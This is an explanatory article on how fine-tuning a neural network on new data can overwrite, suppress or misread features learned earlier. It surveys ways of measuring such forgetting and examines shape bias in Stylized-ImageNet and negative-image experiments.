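# How fine-tuning on a new dataset can overwrite features a model learned earlier

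## What it means for fine-tuning to overwrite a feature

Fine-tuning is the continued training of a neural network on a new dataset, starting from what the network learned on an earlier one. The earlier training, called pretraining, is usually much longer and uses more data. Developers fine-tune because a network that already recognises objects or writes English needs far fewer examples to learn a specialised task than one trained from scratch. But fine-tuning changes the same network that pretraining shaped, so it can undo some of what the network learned. Suppose a network learns from dataset A to recognise objects by their outlines, and is then trained on dataset B, where colour and surface pattern are enough to get the right answers. The network may become good at B while its answers hardly depend on outlines any more. It may have lost the features that detect outlines, or it may still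 have them but no longer use them.

In experiments on image models, A or B is very often ImageNet, a collection of photographs, each labeled with its main object. The standard version, from a 2012 competition, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a model trained to match about 400 million images from the web with their captions. It classifies a picture by comparing the picture with written descriptions of the candidate classes, so it can handle new classes without further training.

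### Why training on B reaches what A built

A network is a stack of layers, each turning one list of numbers into another. The network's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine how the layers do this. The numbers a layer outputs for a given input are called activations, and together they form the layer's representation of that input. A feature is a direction or pattern in the representation that varies with some property of the input. For instance, the activations might move along one direction as the outline in a picture grows more curved.

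Training proceeds in gradient steps. Each step measures the network's error on a small batch of examples, calculates a small change to every weight that would reduce that error, and makes those changes. The calculation uses only the current batch, so once training has moved to dataset B, nothing in the calculation protects what the network learned from dataset A, even though the steps change the same weights.

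Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, worked out the consequences for a deliberately simple network. Feature i has a strength fᵢ in each input and a direction φᵢ in the representation, and the output reads the representation through a single vector w, so that the prediction is ŷ = w · (f₁φ₁ + f₂φ₂ + …). With squared error and step size η, one step of training on B moves the direction of feature i, on average, by

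Δφᵢ = −η · E[(ŷ − y) fᵢ] · w

where y is the right answer and E is the average over B. If the feature never occurs in B, fᵢ is zero and the feature stays where it was. If it does occur, every step drags it along w for as long as the error on B correlates with it. The pull is strongest when A and B both use a feature but in opposite senses. A feature that occurs in B without helping to predict B's answers is also at risk, because B gives the network no incentive to keep it distinct. Outlines occur in practically every photograph, so a shape feature will rarely enjoy the protection of being absent.

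Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, makes features fade even when the new dataset doesn't use them. Features in upper layers are probably at greater risk, since they depend on every layer below them. Masip and colleagues conjecture this, and their experimental results are consistent with it.

### Catastrophic forgetting

The problem became widely known in 1989, when Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts the experiment. The network first trained on the 17 sums of single digits that involve a 1 until it got them all right, then trained only on the 17 sums that involve a 2. Its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five trials on the new ones, to 1% after ten, and to zero by 15. People who learn one list of word pairs and then a conflicting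 list also forget the first, but gradually. McCloskey and Cohen, and Ratcliff soon afterwards, attributed the networks' forgetting to their single set of shared weights, which also lets such networks generalise.

Catastrophic forgetting means a sharp loss of performance on earlier data caused by training on later data. The term refers to performance, but a network can lose a property such as sensitivity to shape without giving worse answers. Shape and texture agree in ordinary photographs, where a cat has both a cat's outline and a cat's fur. A network can therefore shift from relying on shape to relying on texture and score just as well on ordinary photographs, and only images in which the two conflict will expose the shift. After the shift, we can no longer cite the network's reliance on shape as a reason to expect it to handle unusual images. Accuracy on the earlier data can also collapse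 while the features behind it remain in the network.

### Overwritten, suppressed or misread

Take a layer with only two neurons. After training on A it encodes shape along the first neuron and texture along the second, and the output layer reads the first. Training on B can then leave the layer in any of these states:

| State | Direction of shape | Direction of texture | Output layer reads | Could a new output layer recover shape? |
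|---|---|---|---|---|
| After A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | first neuron | yes |
| Shape overwritten | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | second neuron | no |
| Shape suppressed | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | second neuron | yes |
| Shape misread | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | first neuron | yes |

A feature need not shrink to nothing for B to overwrite it. If shape and texture both come to lie along the same direction, no later layer can tell a strong outline from a strong texture. Masip and colleagues measure this crowding with a quantity they call allocated capacity,

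Cᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ·φⱼ)²

which is 1 for a feature at right angles to all others and ½ for two equally strong features that share a line. Later layers cannot win back capacity that an earlier layer has lost. A misread feature that has kept its full capacity needs only an output layer that points the right way again.

Fine-tuning can first suppress a feature in a language model and later overwrite it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on English and French text and then on English alone. Well before the hundredth step of English-only training, the model had almost stopped producing French. Its representations of French lasted longer, and until they began to degrade, the model recovered French at once when French text returned to the training data. After longer training on English, the representations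 degraded, and a relevant French context then helped the model predict French text barely more than an irrelevant one did.

Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, illustrate misreading with a thought experiment in which the neurons that feed the output layer are shuffled. Every feature survives in a new position, but the output layer applies the wrong weight to each one, so accuracy collapses. Something similar seems to happen in ordinary training. In *The Stable Recovery Manifold*, Trivedi and Melwani (2026) trained an image network on ten groups of ten classes, one group after another, and accuracy on the first group fell from 77% to 9%. When they froze the rest of the network and trained a new output layer on the first group, accuracy averaged about 70% over the whole sequence.

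Later training can also affect features of the same network differently. In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) tracked individual features of image classifiers through later training, using a sparse autoencoder, which splits a representation into many narrow features. Some features stayed active. Many seemed to vanish but reappeared once a single linear map translated the new representation into the old one's coordinates. Others did not reappear, but a simple classifier could still predict from the new representation when they would have been active. Filus and colleagues counted a feature as lost only if both methods failed to recover it. Much of the apparent loss was recoverable, though recovery became harder as more tasks followed.

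### The model after A, the model after B, and a control

The 70% that Trivedi and Melwani recovered may not all be memory of the first ten classes. The network had since trained on up to ninety other classes, and a network trained on those alone would also have features for edges, colours and object parts, which help to tell almost any photographs apart. How much of the 70% is memory depends on how well such a network would do on the first ten.

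The basic comparison therefore needs a model trained on A, the same model after further training on B, and a control model trained only on B. The first shows how strong the feature was, the second shows how much of it is left, and the control shows how much of the remainder training on B alone would have produced. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, make the same argument about machine unlearning, the deliberate removal of chosen training data from a model. Comparison with the original model measures how much has changed, but only comparison with models that never saw the data can show whether the change amounts to forgetting. They trained ten such controls from different random starting points, because two networks trained on identical data still differ somewhat.

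In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) made the full comparison with speech-recognition models to study how children adopted abroad lose their first language. They trained one model on German, one on German and then French, and one only on French. To track the loss of German, they connected the second model's sound-processing part to the German model's original text-producing part. Within 4,000 training updates, accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German word fell to 25.9%. It was 25.4% with shuffled sound representations, so judged by its answers, the second model had lost its German, and the combined system was guessing from the preceding text alone. In French, the second model ended up about as accurate as the French-only model, at 93.6% against 93.7%. They also trained a control model on English and then French to measure how much any earlier language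 would contribute.

### Measuring what remains

A linear probe tests what a simple classifier can predict from a network's representation. The researcher freezes the network, records the activations h of one layer for many inputs, and trains a classifier, softmax(Wh + b), to predict some property of the inputs from h. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Probe error needs a baseline, because even random features can lower it. In the paper's example with handwritten digits, probe error fell from 8% on the raw input to 2% on the random features of an untrained network.

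Davari and colleagues used probes to measure forgetting. They trained one probe for task A before the network learned task B and another afterwards, then subtracted the second probe's accuracy from the first's. They split CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, into two tasks of five classes. After the second task, the network's accuracy on the first had dropped from 85% to about 64%, while the accuracy of the probe on its last block of layers had dropped by only 5.7 points. In some longer sequences of tasks, probe accuracy on the first task even rose during later training. Retaining old features can't explain a rise, so the later data must have built features that also suited the first task, an effect that a control model is meant to detect. The drop in probe accuracy is one of several measures of forgetting, and *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning* (2025)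 notes that the field has no settled definition of forgetting in representations.

In the speech experiment, Plantinga and colleagues used probes to identify German speech sounds. The model that had switched from German to French clearly beat the French-only model in the lowest four of its twelve layers, beat it by less in the middle four, and had no advantage in the top four. Training on French had overwritten whatever those top layers had encoded about German sounds beyond what a model also learns from French.

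Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, needs no labels. It compares two representations of the same n inputs, which may come from two networks or from one network at two stages. Let X and Y hold the activations, with one row per input and one column per neuron, and subtract from each column its mean. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, define the linear version as

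CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The numerator equals the sum, over all pairs of inputs, of the pair's similarity in X times its similarity in Y. The score is therefore high when both networks place the same inputs close together and the same inputs far apart, and it runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a representation, shuffling its neurons or scaling all of it by one factor leaves the score unchanged. Stretching some directions more than others does not, so a low score is evidence of change and not necessarily of loss. Here too the control sets the scale. On images of the class they had left out of training, the ten control networks of Yong and colleagues scored about 0.80 against one another.

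The relearning test retrains the lost ability and counts the steps until it returns. Hetherington and Seidenberg applied it to neural networks in 1989, adapting it from Hermann Ebbinghaus's nineteenth-century studies of human memory. As French reports, they found that networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn it very quickly, though later work found cases of deeper forgetting. Because retraining involves all the weights, the test can detect traces that a probe on a single layer would miss. But relearning speed alone can mislead. Yong and colleagues retrained several "unlearned" image models on five pictures of the forgotten class. One model regained 90% accuracy on that class within five epochs (passes through the retraining data), but by then it misclassified every picture from the other classes. A model unlearned with a different method took 25 to 35 epochs and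 kept about 80% accuracy on the other classes. Seven of the ten controls reached the threshold, after 44 to 48 epochs.

The speech model trained on German and then French relearned its lost German in 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only model needed to learn it. It also needed 12.8% fewer steps than the model trained on English and then French, so most of the advantage came from the earlier German training and little from having trained on just any earlier language.

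Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, used a stricter control on a language model with 1.5 billion weights. The control had been trained on the same invented names and possible answers, but never on the statements that joined them. After both versions had trained on a stream of other facts, the version that had previously learned a fact relearned it faster than the control learned it. Relearning took about 18% fewer training updates than learning wholly new facts. The forgetting was only partial, so the version that had learned the facts began relearning with a head start, but its advantage remained after a statistical correction for this.

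These savings are much smaller than those Luo and colleagues saw, where the model recovered its French immediately, soon after it had stopped producing it. A model that needs 82% or 86% of the original effort to regain an ability has kept a little of it and has to relearn most of it.

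## Image models trained on stylized pictures, then on ordinary photographs

In 2018, a group based in Tübingen studied whether image networks rely on shape or texture. They made test pictures in which shape and texture indicate different objects, and a training set in which texture doesn't help identify the object. A network trained on that set classified pictures mostly by shape. The group trained another network, Shape-ResNet, on a mixture of that set and ordinary photographs, then fine-tuned it on the photographs alone. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy, but later measurements showed that its reliance on shape was much closer to that of a network never trained on the set than to that of the first network.

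### Stylized-ImageNet and the cue-conflict test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) studied convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan a picture with small filters and combine the results layer by layer. A common assumption was that these networks recognise a cat by combining edges into ears and legs, then ears and legs into a cat's outline. To test this, the group needed pictures with the shape of one thing and the texture of another.

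They collected 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle, and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or many bottles packed side by side. They kept only pictures that all four of the networks under test classified correctly. Then they used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 combinations, for example a cat with the skin of an elephant. If a network answers "cat", that is a shape decision, and if it answers "elephant", a texture decision. Shape bias is the share of shape decisions among the two:

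shape bias = N(shape) / (N(shape) + N(texture))

The calculation excludes any other answer, along with the 80 pictures whose shape and texture come from the same category. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) ran six networks on the remaining 1,200 pictures and could use only 669 to 877 answers per network.

People who saw each picture for a fifth of a second had a shape bias of 95.9%. Four networks trained on ImageNet had shape biases between 17.2% and 42.9%. One of them, a widely used 50-layer network called ResNet-50, had a shape bias of 22.1%.

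Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks relied on texture because of their training data. If fur is enough to identify a cat in ImageNet, training puts little pressure on the network to learn the cat's outline. So they repainted every ImageNet picture once, in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434, and kept the picture's label. In the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, the brushwork carries almost no information about the object, while the outline mostly survives. They used a different style-transfer method from the one used to make the test pictures, so that a network could not do well on the test just by getting used to one method's artifacts.

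They checked that texture had become useless by testing BagNets, variants of ResNet-50 that can only combine evidence from small patches. With patches nine pixels wide, a BagNet put the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but for only 10.0% of stylized ones after training on those. The full ResNet-50 scored 92.9% and 79.0%. Training on stylized pictures also transferred much better than training on ordinary ones. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs scored 16.4% on stylized pictures, whereas one trained on stylized pictures scored 82.6% on ordinary photographs without any further training.

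Training on Stylized-ImageNet for 60 epochs raised the shape bias of ResNet-50 from 22% to 81%. All the networks in these experiments started from weights already trained on ImageNet, because this worked better than starting from scratch. The increase therefore came from fine-tuning a network that had previously been biased towards texture.

### What the last round of ImageNet training changed

The shape-biased network was mediocre at classifying ordinary photographs. To get the advantages of both datasets, Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the two combined for 45 epochs. They then fine-tuned it on ImageNet alone for 60 more epochs, starting with a tenth of the usual step size, to produce the Shape-ResNet. The table gives results for all four training schemes.

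| Training | Top-1 accuracy, ImageNet | Top-5 accuracy, ImageNet | Detection, Pascal VOC | Detection, MS COCO | Corruption error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 76.13 | 92.86 | 70.7 | 52.3 | 76.7 |
| Stylized only | 60.18 | 82.62 | 70.6 | 51.9 | 77.3 |
| Both together | 74.59 | 92.14 | 74.0 | 53.8 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ImageNet (Shape-ResNet) | 76.72 | 93.28 | 75.1 | 55.2 | 73.8 |

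Top-1 accuracy counts only the network's first guess. The detection scores measure how well a system built on each network draws boxes around objects in two other collections of photographs, after training on those collections. Corruption error is measured on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of ImageNet pictures damaged in 15 ways, such as noise, blur, snow and heavy compression, at five strengths. The network's errors are given as a percentage of those made by AlexNet, an older network.

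The last step, fine-tuning on ordinary photographs, improved accuracy and object detection. The resulting Shape-ResNet beat the ordinary network by 0.59 points on ImageNet and 4.4 points on Pascal VOC. But fine-tuning also raised corruption error from 69.3 to 73.8, which cut the network's advantage over the ordinary one by about three fifths, from 7.4 points to 2.9. Accuracy on undamaged pictures rose during the same step, which would normally lower errors on damaged ones a little.

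The advantage over the ordinary network shrank from 15.0 points to 1.9 on pixelated pictures and from 13.6 to 3.9 on pictures with Gaussian noise, but only from 5.0 to 3.8 on pictures with altered contrast.

These corruption errors are the clearest evidence of a loss in this case, because they cover one network before and after fine-tuning, as well as a control. Geirhos and colleagues report no shape bias measurements for the Shape-ResNet, despite its name, or for the jointly trained network it came from.

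Chen and colleagues measured a shape bias of 81.37% for the network trained only on stylized pictures. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, 79.7% of decisions followed texture, which leaves a shape bias of about 20%, compared with 22.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. They describe the fine-tuned network as having trained only on stylized pictures before ImageNet, but their label for it names both datasets, so it may be the Shape-ResNet. Either way, it had no more shape bias after fine-tuning than a network that never trained on stylized pictures.

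To look for changes inside the network, Chen and colleagues also matched each channel (the output of one filter) to one of about 1,400 concepts. They compared the image regions where the channel was active with regions that people had labeled as showing each concept, and chose the best match. The stylized-only network had more channels for colours and textures than an ordinary network, and fewer for objects and their parts. The fine-tuned network had fewer texture channels than the stylized-only network, and more for objects and parts.

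A network that judges by shape can still have more texture detectors, because a channel's label is a poor guide to its use. When Chen and colleagues switched off one AlexNet channel labelled "spiralled", 18 shape decisions and 22 texture decisions changed, probably because clocks and wheels are round. The channel counts are good evidence that fine-tuning changed the network's middle layers, not just its output, but they don't measure how much shape information was left.

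### Estimating how many neurons encode shape

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, tried to measure shape information in the representation itself. They took single-object photographs from Pascal VOC and repainted each in five textures. They then paired images that shared either shape (the same photograph in two textures) or texture (two photographs from different categories in the same texture).

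If a neuron encodes shape, its activations for the two members of a shape pair should be similar. Write zᵢᵃ and zᵢᵇ for the activations of neuron i on the first and second picture of a pair. Over many pairs, their correlation is

ρᵢ = Cov(zᵢᵃ, zᵢᵇ) / √(Var(zᵢᵃ) · Var(zᵢᵇ))

The quantity of real interest is mutual information, which measures how much one activation reveals about the other. It is harder to estimate than a correlation, but if the neuron's activations follow a bell curve, the correlation sets a floor under it:

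MI(zᵢᵃ, zᵢᵇ) ≥ −½ log(1 − ρᵢ²)

A correlation of zero guarantees nothing. With natural logarithms, a correlation of 0.5 guarantees 0.14 units and one of 0.9 guarantees 0.83. Islam and colleagues take this as their reason for working with correlations. They add up ρᵢ over all neurons, once for shape pairs and once for texture pairs, to get a score for each. A fixed baseline score, which depends only on the number of neurons, stands for everything else, such as colour and lighting. A softmax, the function that classifiers use to turn scores into probabilities, converts the three scores into shares that add up to one:

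share of k = exp(sₖ) / (exp(s_shape) + exp(s_texture) + exp(s_baseline))

Multiplying a share by the number of neurons in the layer gives the estimate. For the last stage of ResNet-50, which has 2,048 neurons, the results were:

| Training | Shape neurons | Texture neurons | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 349 | 692 | 1,007 |
| Stylized only | 536 | 477 | 1,035 |
| Both, then ImageNet (Shape-ResNet) | 376 | 640 | 1,032 |

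Stylized training added 187 shape neurons to the ordinary network's 349. The Shape-ResNet has 27 more than the ordinary network, so it keeps about 14% of that increase. It keeps a little more of the change in texture neurons, 52 out of 215, or 24%.

The neuron counts are shares of a whole, so the 349 are not particular neurons that anyone has identified. The scale also doesn't start at zero, because a softmax gives every concept a positive share, even one with a score of zero. The BagNet with nine-pixel patches gets 276 shape neurons, though it cannot detect the whole outline of anything larger than a patch. The softmax also makes the scale nonlinear, which could distort the 14%. The logarithm of the ratio between a network's shape count and its remainder avoids this, because it equals the network's shape score minus a baseline that is the same for all three networks. On that scale the Shape-ResNet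 keeps about 12% of the gain, so the nonlinearity makes little difference.

ResNet-152, which has three times as many layers as ResNet-50, has 371 shape neurons after ordinary ImageNet training, 22 more than ResNet-50. By this estimate, all of the Shape-ResNet's training on stylized pictures added about as many shape neurons, 27, as the extra layers did. Islam and colleagues found that their estimates shifted slightly when they trained networks afresh, and they give no margin of error for the 27.

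In the fourth of the five stages, 15.3% of the ordinary network's neurons encode shape, compared with 17.7% in both the stylized-only network and the Shape-ResNet. In the fifth stage, the figures are 17.0% for the ordinary network, 26.2% for the stylized-only network and 18.4% for the Shape-ResNet. So the Shape-ResNet has all of the stylized-only network's small gain over the ordinary network at stage four, but little of its large gain at stage five. This is what we would expect if fine-tuning mostly disturbs upper layers, as Masip and colleagues conjectured.

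Joint training is another possible explanation. Fine-tuning started from the jointly trained network, whose shape neurons Islam and colleagues did not measure, and not from the stylized-only network, which had 536. Half the pictures in joint training are ordinary photographs, which a network can classify well by texture, so the joint network may have had far fewer than 536 shape neurons before fine-tuning. If it had 420, for example, fine-tuning kept 27 of its 71 extra neurons, or 38%. The 14% figure reflects the combined effect of joint training and fine-tuning, so we cannot tell from it how much fine-tuning did alone.

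### Reading outlines from the frozen network

Islam and colleagues also used a measurement that doesn't depend on counting neurons. They froze each network and trained a small read-out of three convolutional layers on its last representation. One version of the read-out classified each pixel as object or background, which required only the object's outline. Another labeled each pixel with the object's class. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions, as a percentage of the area that either covers.

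| Training | Outline, ordinary photographs | Class, ordinary photographs | Outline, stylized pictures | Class, stylized pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 79.8 | 61.6 | 45.7 | 8.5 |
| Stylized only | 76.4 | 53.7 | 60.3 | 26.4 |
| Both, then ImageNet (Shape-ResNet) | 77.8 | 58.0 | 44.5 | 9.0 |

On stylized pictures, the Shape-ResNet does no better overall than the ordinary network. Its outline score is 1.2 points lower, and its class score is only half a point higher, whereas stylized-only training raises the class score by 17.9 points. On this test, the Shape-ResNet therefore keeps almost none of the gain from stylized-only training, compared with a seventh in the neuron estimate.

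On ordinary photographs, by contrast, outlines could be recovered with the read-out from all three networks. The ordinary ImageNet network scored 79.8, compared with 82.2 for a ResNet-50 that Islam and colleagues trained in full for the task and 58.0 for a frozen network with random weights. Evidently, a network that classifies by texture can still encode an object's outline.

The low scores on stylized pictures may therefore have less to do with missing outlines than with how Islam and colleagues trained the read-out. They trained it only on ordinary photographs, then applied it to stylized pictures without retraining. The read-out learned which activations go with an object's edge in photographs. If heavy brushwork changes those activations, the read-out will make errors even where the network still encodes the outline in another form, just as an output layer does when the features it relies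 on have changed. The test shows whether a network encodes outlines the same way regardless of texture. The stylized-only network does so to a considerable degree, and the Shape-ResNet no more than an ordinary network. Testing whether the outline is encoded at all would require training the read-out on stylized pictures too.

Islam and colleagues also used the read-out to check the supposed shape neurons. When they silenced the 100 neurons of the stylized-only network that were most specific to shape, the class score on ordinary photographs fell from 53.7 to 37.1. They took this as support for their method, but silencing the 100 neurons most specific to neither shape nor texture lowered the score almost as much, to 37.3. A clear difference appeared only when they silenced more neurons. With 200 silenced, the score was 31.4 for the shape neurons and 34.8 for the others, and with 300 it was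 25.8 and 30.1. The estimate is probably better for summarizing a whole layer than for finding the neurons that matter for shape.

### Shape information in networks that judge by texture

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith came closer to testing whether shape information is present in a network. Islam and colleagues describe the method as a linear probe trained on late-stage features to predict the shape labels of stylized pictures. Because the probe learns from stylized pictures directly, it can use whatever form the shape information takes in them. The networks classified mostly by texture, whatever their architecture or training objective, but shape could still be decoded from their hidden layers. In this report's terms, an ordinary ImageNet network suppresses shape. Hermann and colleagues also found that CNNs trained on pictures with conflicting shape and texture learn to classify by shape at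 least as easily as by texture, so the texture bias does not arise simply because shape is too hard for them to learn.

*Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?* (Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that supports the same conclusion. It used a smaller network, ResNet-18, and 20 of the ImageNet classes. Such networks contain normalization layers, which bring each feature map (a filter's output across the picture) to a standard mean and spread, then multiply it by a learned scale and add a learned shift. Mummadi and colleagues took a network trained on ordinary photographs and fine-tuned only these scales and shifts on stylized pictures, leaving every filter unchanged.

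Accuracy on stylized pictures rose from 42% to 68%. The network classified 130 of 400 cue-conflict pictures by shape, up from 63. Among the 100 pictures whose texture also belonged to one of the 20 classes, it classified 13 by texture, down from 39. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks learn shape features but give them little weight.

That interpretation is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't quite prove it. Tuning the scales and shifts at every level of a network can do more than strengthen or weaken existing features, because each change alters the next layer's input and new combinations of features may form. Applying the same tuning to a network with random filters would show how much shape sensitivity it can produce without previously learned filters.

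These results make it unlikely that fine-tuning on ImageNet destroyed the Shape-ResNet's shape information in general. Ordinary ImageNet training leaves much of that information in place, and the Shape-ResNet had that training as well as stylized training. It seems to have lost what stylized training had added, which was a representation of shape that stays stable when the texture changes and a tendency to classify images by it. It is still unclear whether the stable representation is gone or just unused. Applying Hermann and colleagues' decoding test to the jointly trained network, the Shape-ResNet and an ordinary network would largely answer that question.

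It is also unclear how well "shape" describes what stylized training adds. In *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Shape Bias?*, Wen, Li and Lee (2023) used a test that doesn't involve style transfer. They made two scrambled versions of each of 2,400 ImageNet pictures, keeping the texture and many local forms but distorting the overall shape. The network has to pick out the original from the three, and its choice is the picture whose final-layer features are furthest from those of the other two. Guessing would be right a third of the time. People got 85.5% right and an ordinary ResNet-50 got 69.4%. A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet did no better than the ordinary one.

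Wen and colleagues conclude that stylized training teaches a network to ignore style and use local shapes, such as an owl's eye, rather than the overall form. Their test can miss a feature that is present but contributes too little to the distance between representations to decide the choice. But their doubt about whether the network uses overall form also applies to the neuron estimate. The two images in a shape pair are the same photograph in different textures, so they share the background, layout and object class as well as the outline. A neuron that responds to any of these while ignoring texture adds to the shape score.

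### Whether shape features cause the robustness

Geirhos and colleagues thought that relying on shape made their networks robust. Noise, rain and snow easily spoil local textures, they argued, but leave an object's shape relatively stable. In their tests with distorted pictures, the stylized-only network beat the ordinary one on every kind of distortion except blurring. If they were right, whether a network stays robust after fine-tuning should depend on whether it keeps its shape bias.

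The paper's table of corruption errors doesn't fit well with the idea that shape bias makes a network robust. The network trained only on stylized pictures has a shape bias of 81% and a corruption error of 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 76.7. Its weak accuracy on clean photographs explains some of that error. But stylized pictures, besides having uninformative textures, vary far more in appearance than photographs do, and that variety could make a network robust whether or not it uses shape.

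Mummadi and colleagues separated the two. They used an edge detector to turn their training photographs into black-and-white line drawings, which keep the outlines but have no texture or variety of style. They also made stylized line drawings, and images that blend a stylized line drawing and a photograph in equal parts. Each network trained on one of these sets for 75 epochs, then on the same set together with ordinary photographs for another 75. In this second stage, the network in the table's fifth row trained on stylized pictures instead of line drawings. All the networks ended at about 87% accuracy on ordinary photographs, so differences in overall accuracy can't explain the differences in robustness. The shape biases in the table are calculated from the counts of shape and texture decisions on 100 cue-conflict pictures.

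| Training pictures | Shape decisions | Texture decisions | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7 |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6 |
| Line drawings | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0 |
| Stylized line drawings | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8 |
| Line drawings, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6 |
| Blend of stylized drawing and photograph | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0 |

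Training on line drawings raised the shape bias from 22% to 75% but lowered accuracy on corrupted pictures by almost three points. The blend gave the best accuracy on corrupted pictures, although only plain photographs produced a lower shape bias. Every training set that involved style transfer improved robustness. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylization works as a strong form of data augmentation, which means varying the training pictures so that a network learns to ignore the variation. They consider shape bias mostly a by-product.

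The supporting claim that line drawings produce a stronger shape bias than stylized photographs depends on how shape bias is measured. The network trained on line drawings made more shape decisions, 46 against 34. But the network trained on stylized photographs made almost no texture decisions, so its shape bias is higher by the usual ratio, 94% against 75%. The main conclusion still holds, because neither measure ranks the six networks by robustness. It also held in a larger test with 200 classes, where the network trained on line drawings and then on stylized photographs made more shape decisions than the one trained on stylized photographs alone (337 against 273 out of 880) but classified fewer corrupted pictures correctly (47.7% against 52.4%).

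In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) widened the comparison to 48 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet in different ways. The clearest pattern was that networks with more shape bias were less accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Networks trained on deliberately deceptive pictures followed a different pattern from the rest. Among the others, shape bias had no significant relation to robustness against corruptions such as noise or snow, but it correlated moderately with accuracy on sketches, cartoons and stylized pictures, which lack the usual texture. Shape bias may therefore still be worth preserving in a network that will be used on such pictures. The link with ordinary accuracy also makes the Shape-ResNet's history less surprising, because its last 60 epochs rewarded only accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, and the networks most accurate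 on those pictures were texture-biased.

Fine-tuning on photographs does not always remove a bias toward shape. In a supplementary experiment, Mummadi and colleagues trained networks on line drawings and then on ordinary photographs alone. A DenseNet-121 trained this way classified 164 of 400 cue-conflict pictures by shape, compared with 167 for a network whose training continued to include line drawings and 55 for a control trained only on photographs. For MobileNetV2, a smaller network, the corresponding numbers were 148, 160 and 90.

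The Shape-ResNet lacked two protections that may explain the difference. Mummadi and colleagues froze the first convolutional layer and the first normalization layer's scales and shifts during fine-tuning, because they had noticed that this kept more of the shape bias. They also used style randomization, which replaces the mean and spread of each feature map with random values whenever the network processes a photograph. This kept texture an unreliable cue throughout the second stage. The controls also used style randomization, so it can't by itself account for the gap between 164 and 55, but it may have helped the effects of the early training last.

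The preserved shape bias did not make the models more robust. On corrupted pictures, the DenseNet trained first on line drawings scored 62.4%, compared with 62.7% for its control, and the MobileNet scored 56.6%, compared with 56.5% for its control.

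## Image models trained first on blurred or negative images

In the line-drawing experiments of Mummadi and colleagues, a frozen first layer and randomized styles may have helped shape bias survive training on photographs. Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues used neither in *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), and the property their network learned early still survived almost intact. They trained the network on letters, then on digits, and tested it on digits with light and dark reversed.

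### Letters, digits and their negatives

A negative image replaces each pixel's brightness x with 1 − x. Edges stay where they were, so people usually recognise negatives easily, but networks often don't. Hosseini and colleagues trained a network with six convolutional layers on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It classified 99.5% of ordinary test digits correctly but under 30% of negative ones.

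The two-stage experiment added notMNIST, a collection of the letters A to J in many typefaces. The network first trained for 100 epochs on the letters and their negatives, with each negative labeled as the same letter. It then trained for 100 epochs on ordinary digits alone. It classified 95.4% of negative digits correctly, although it had never seen one, compared with 29.1% for a control that started from random weights. Training on the letters, their negatives and the ordinary digits together gave 99.8%.

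Hosseini and colleagues call this property shape bias, but they did not use the cue-conflict test. Their pictures do not combine one object's shape with another's texture, so a high score shows only that the network can still recognize objects when brightness is reversed.

A second version changed only the labels of the negative letters, shifting each by one so that a negative A was labelled B. After the same fine-tuning on digits, this network classified only about 30% of negative digits correctly, no better than the control. It had trained on the same pictures for just as long, so exposure to negatives alone can't explain the 95.4%. With matching labels, the network reduces its error by assigning an A and its negative to the same class, which favours features that don't depend on which side of an edge is lighter. With shifted labels, the same outline belongs to class A in one picture and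 class B in its negative, so the network has to keep track of brightness, the only difference between the two.

To check this, Hosseini and colleagues compared the network's output probabilities P(X) for a digit with those for its negative, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = E[ Σᵢ P(X)ᵢ · log( P(X)ᵢ / P(1 − X)ᵢ ) ]

D is zero if the network always gives both pictures the same probabilities. With matching labels, D was low during the letter stage, before the network had trained on any digits, and it stayed low during fine-tuning. With shifted labels, D was much higher in both stages. So the network trained with shifted labels never acquired the tolerance, rather than losing it during fine-tuning.

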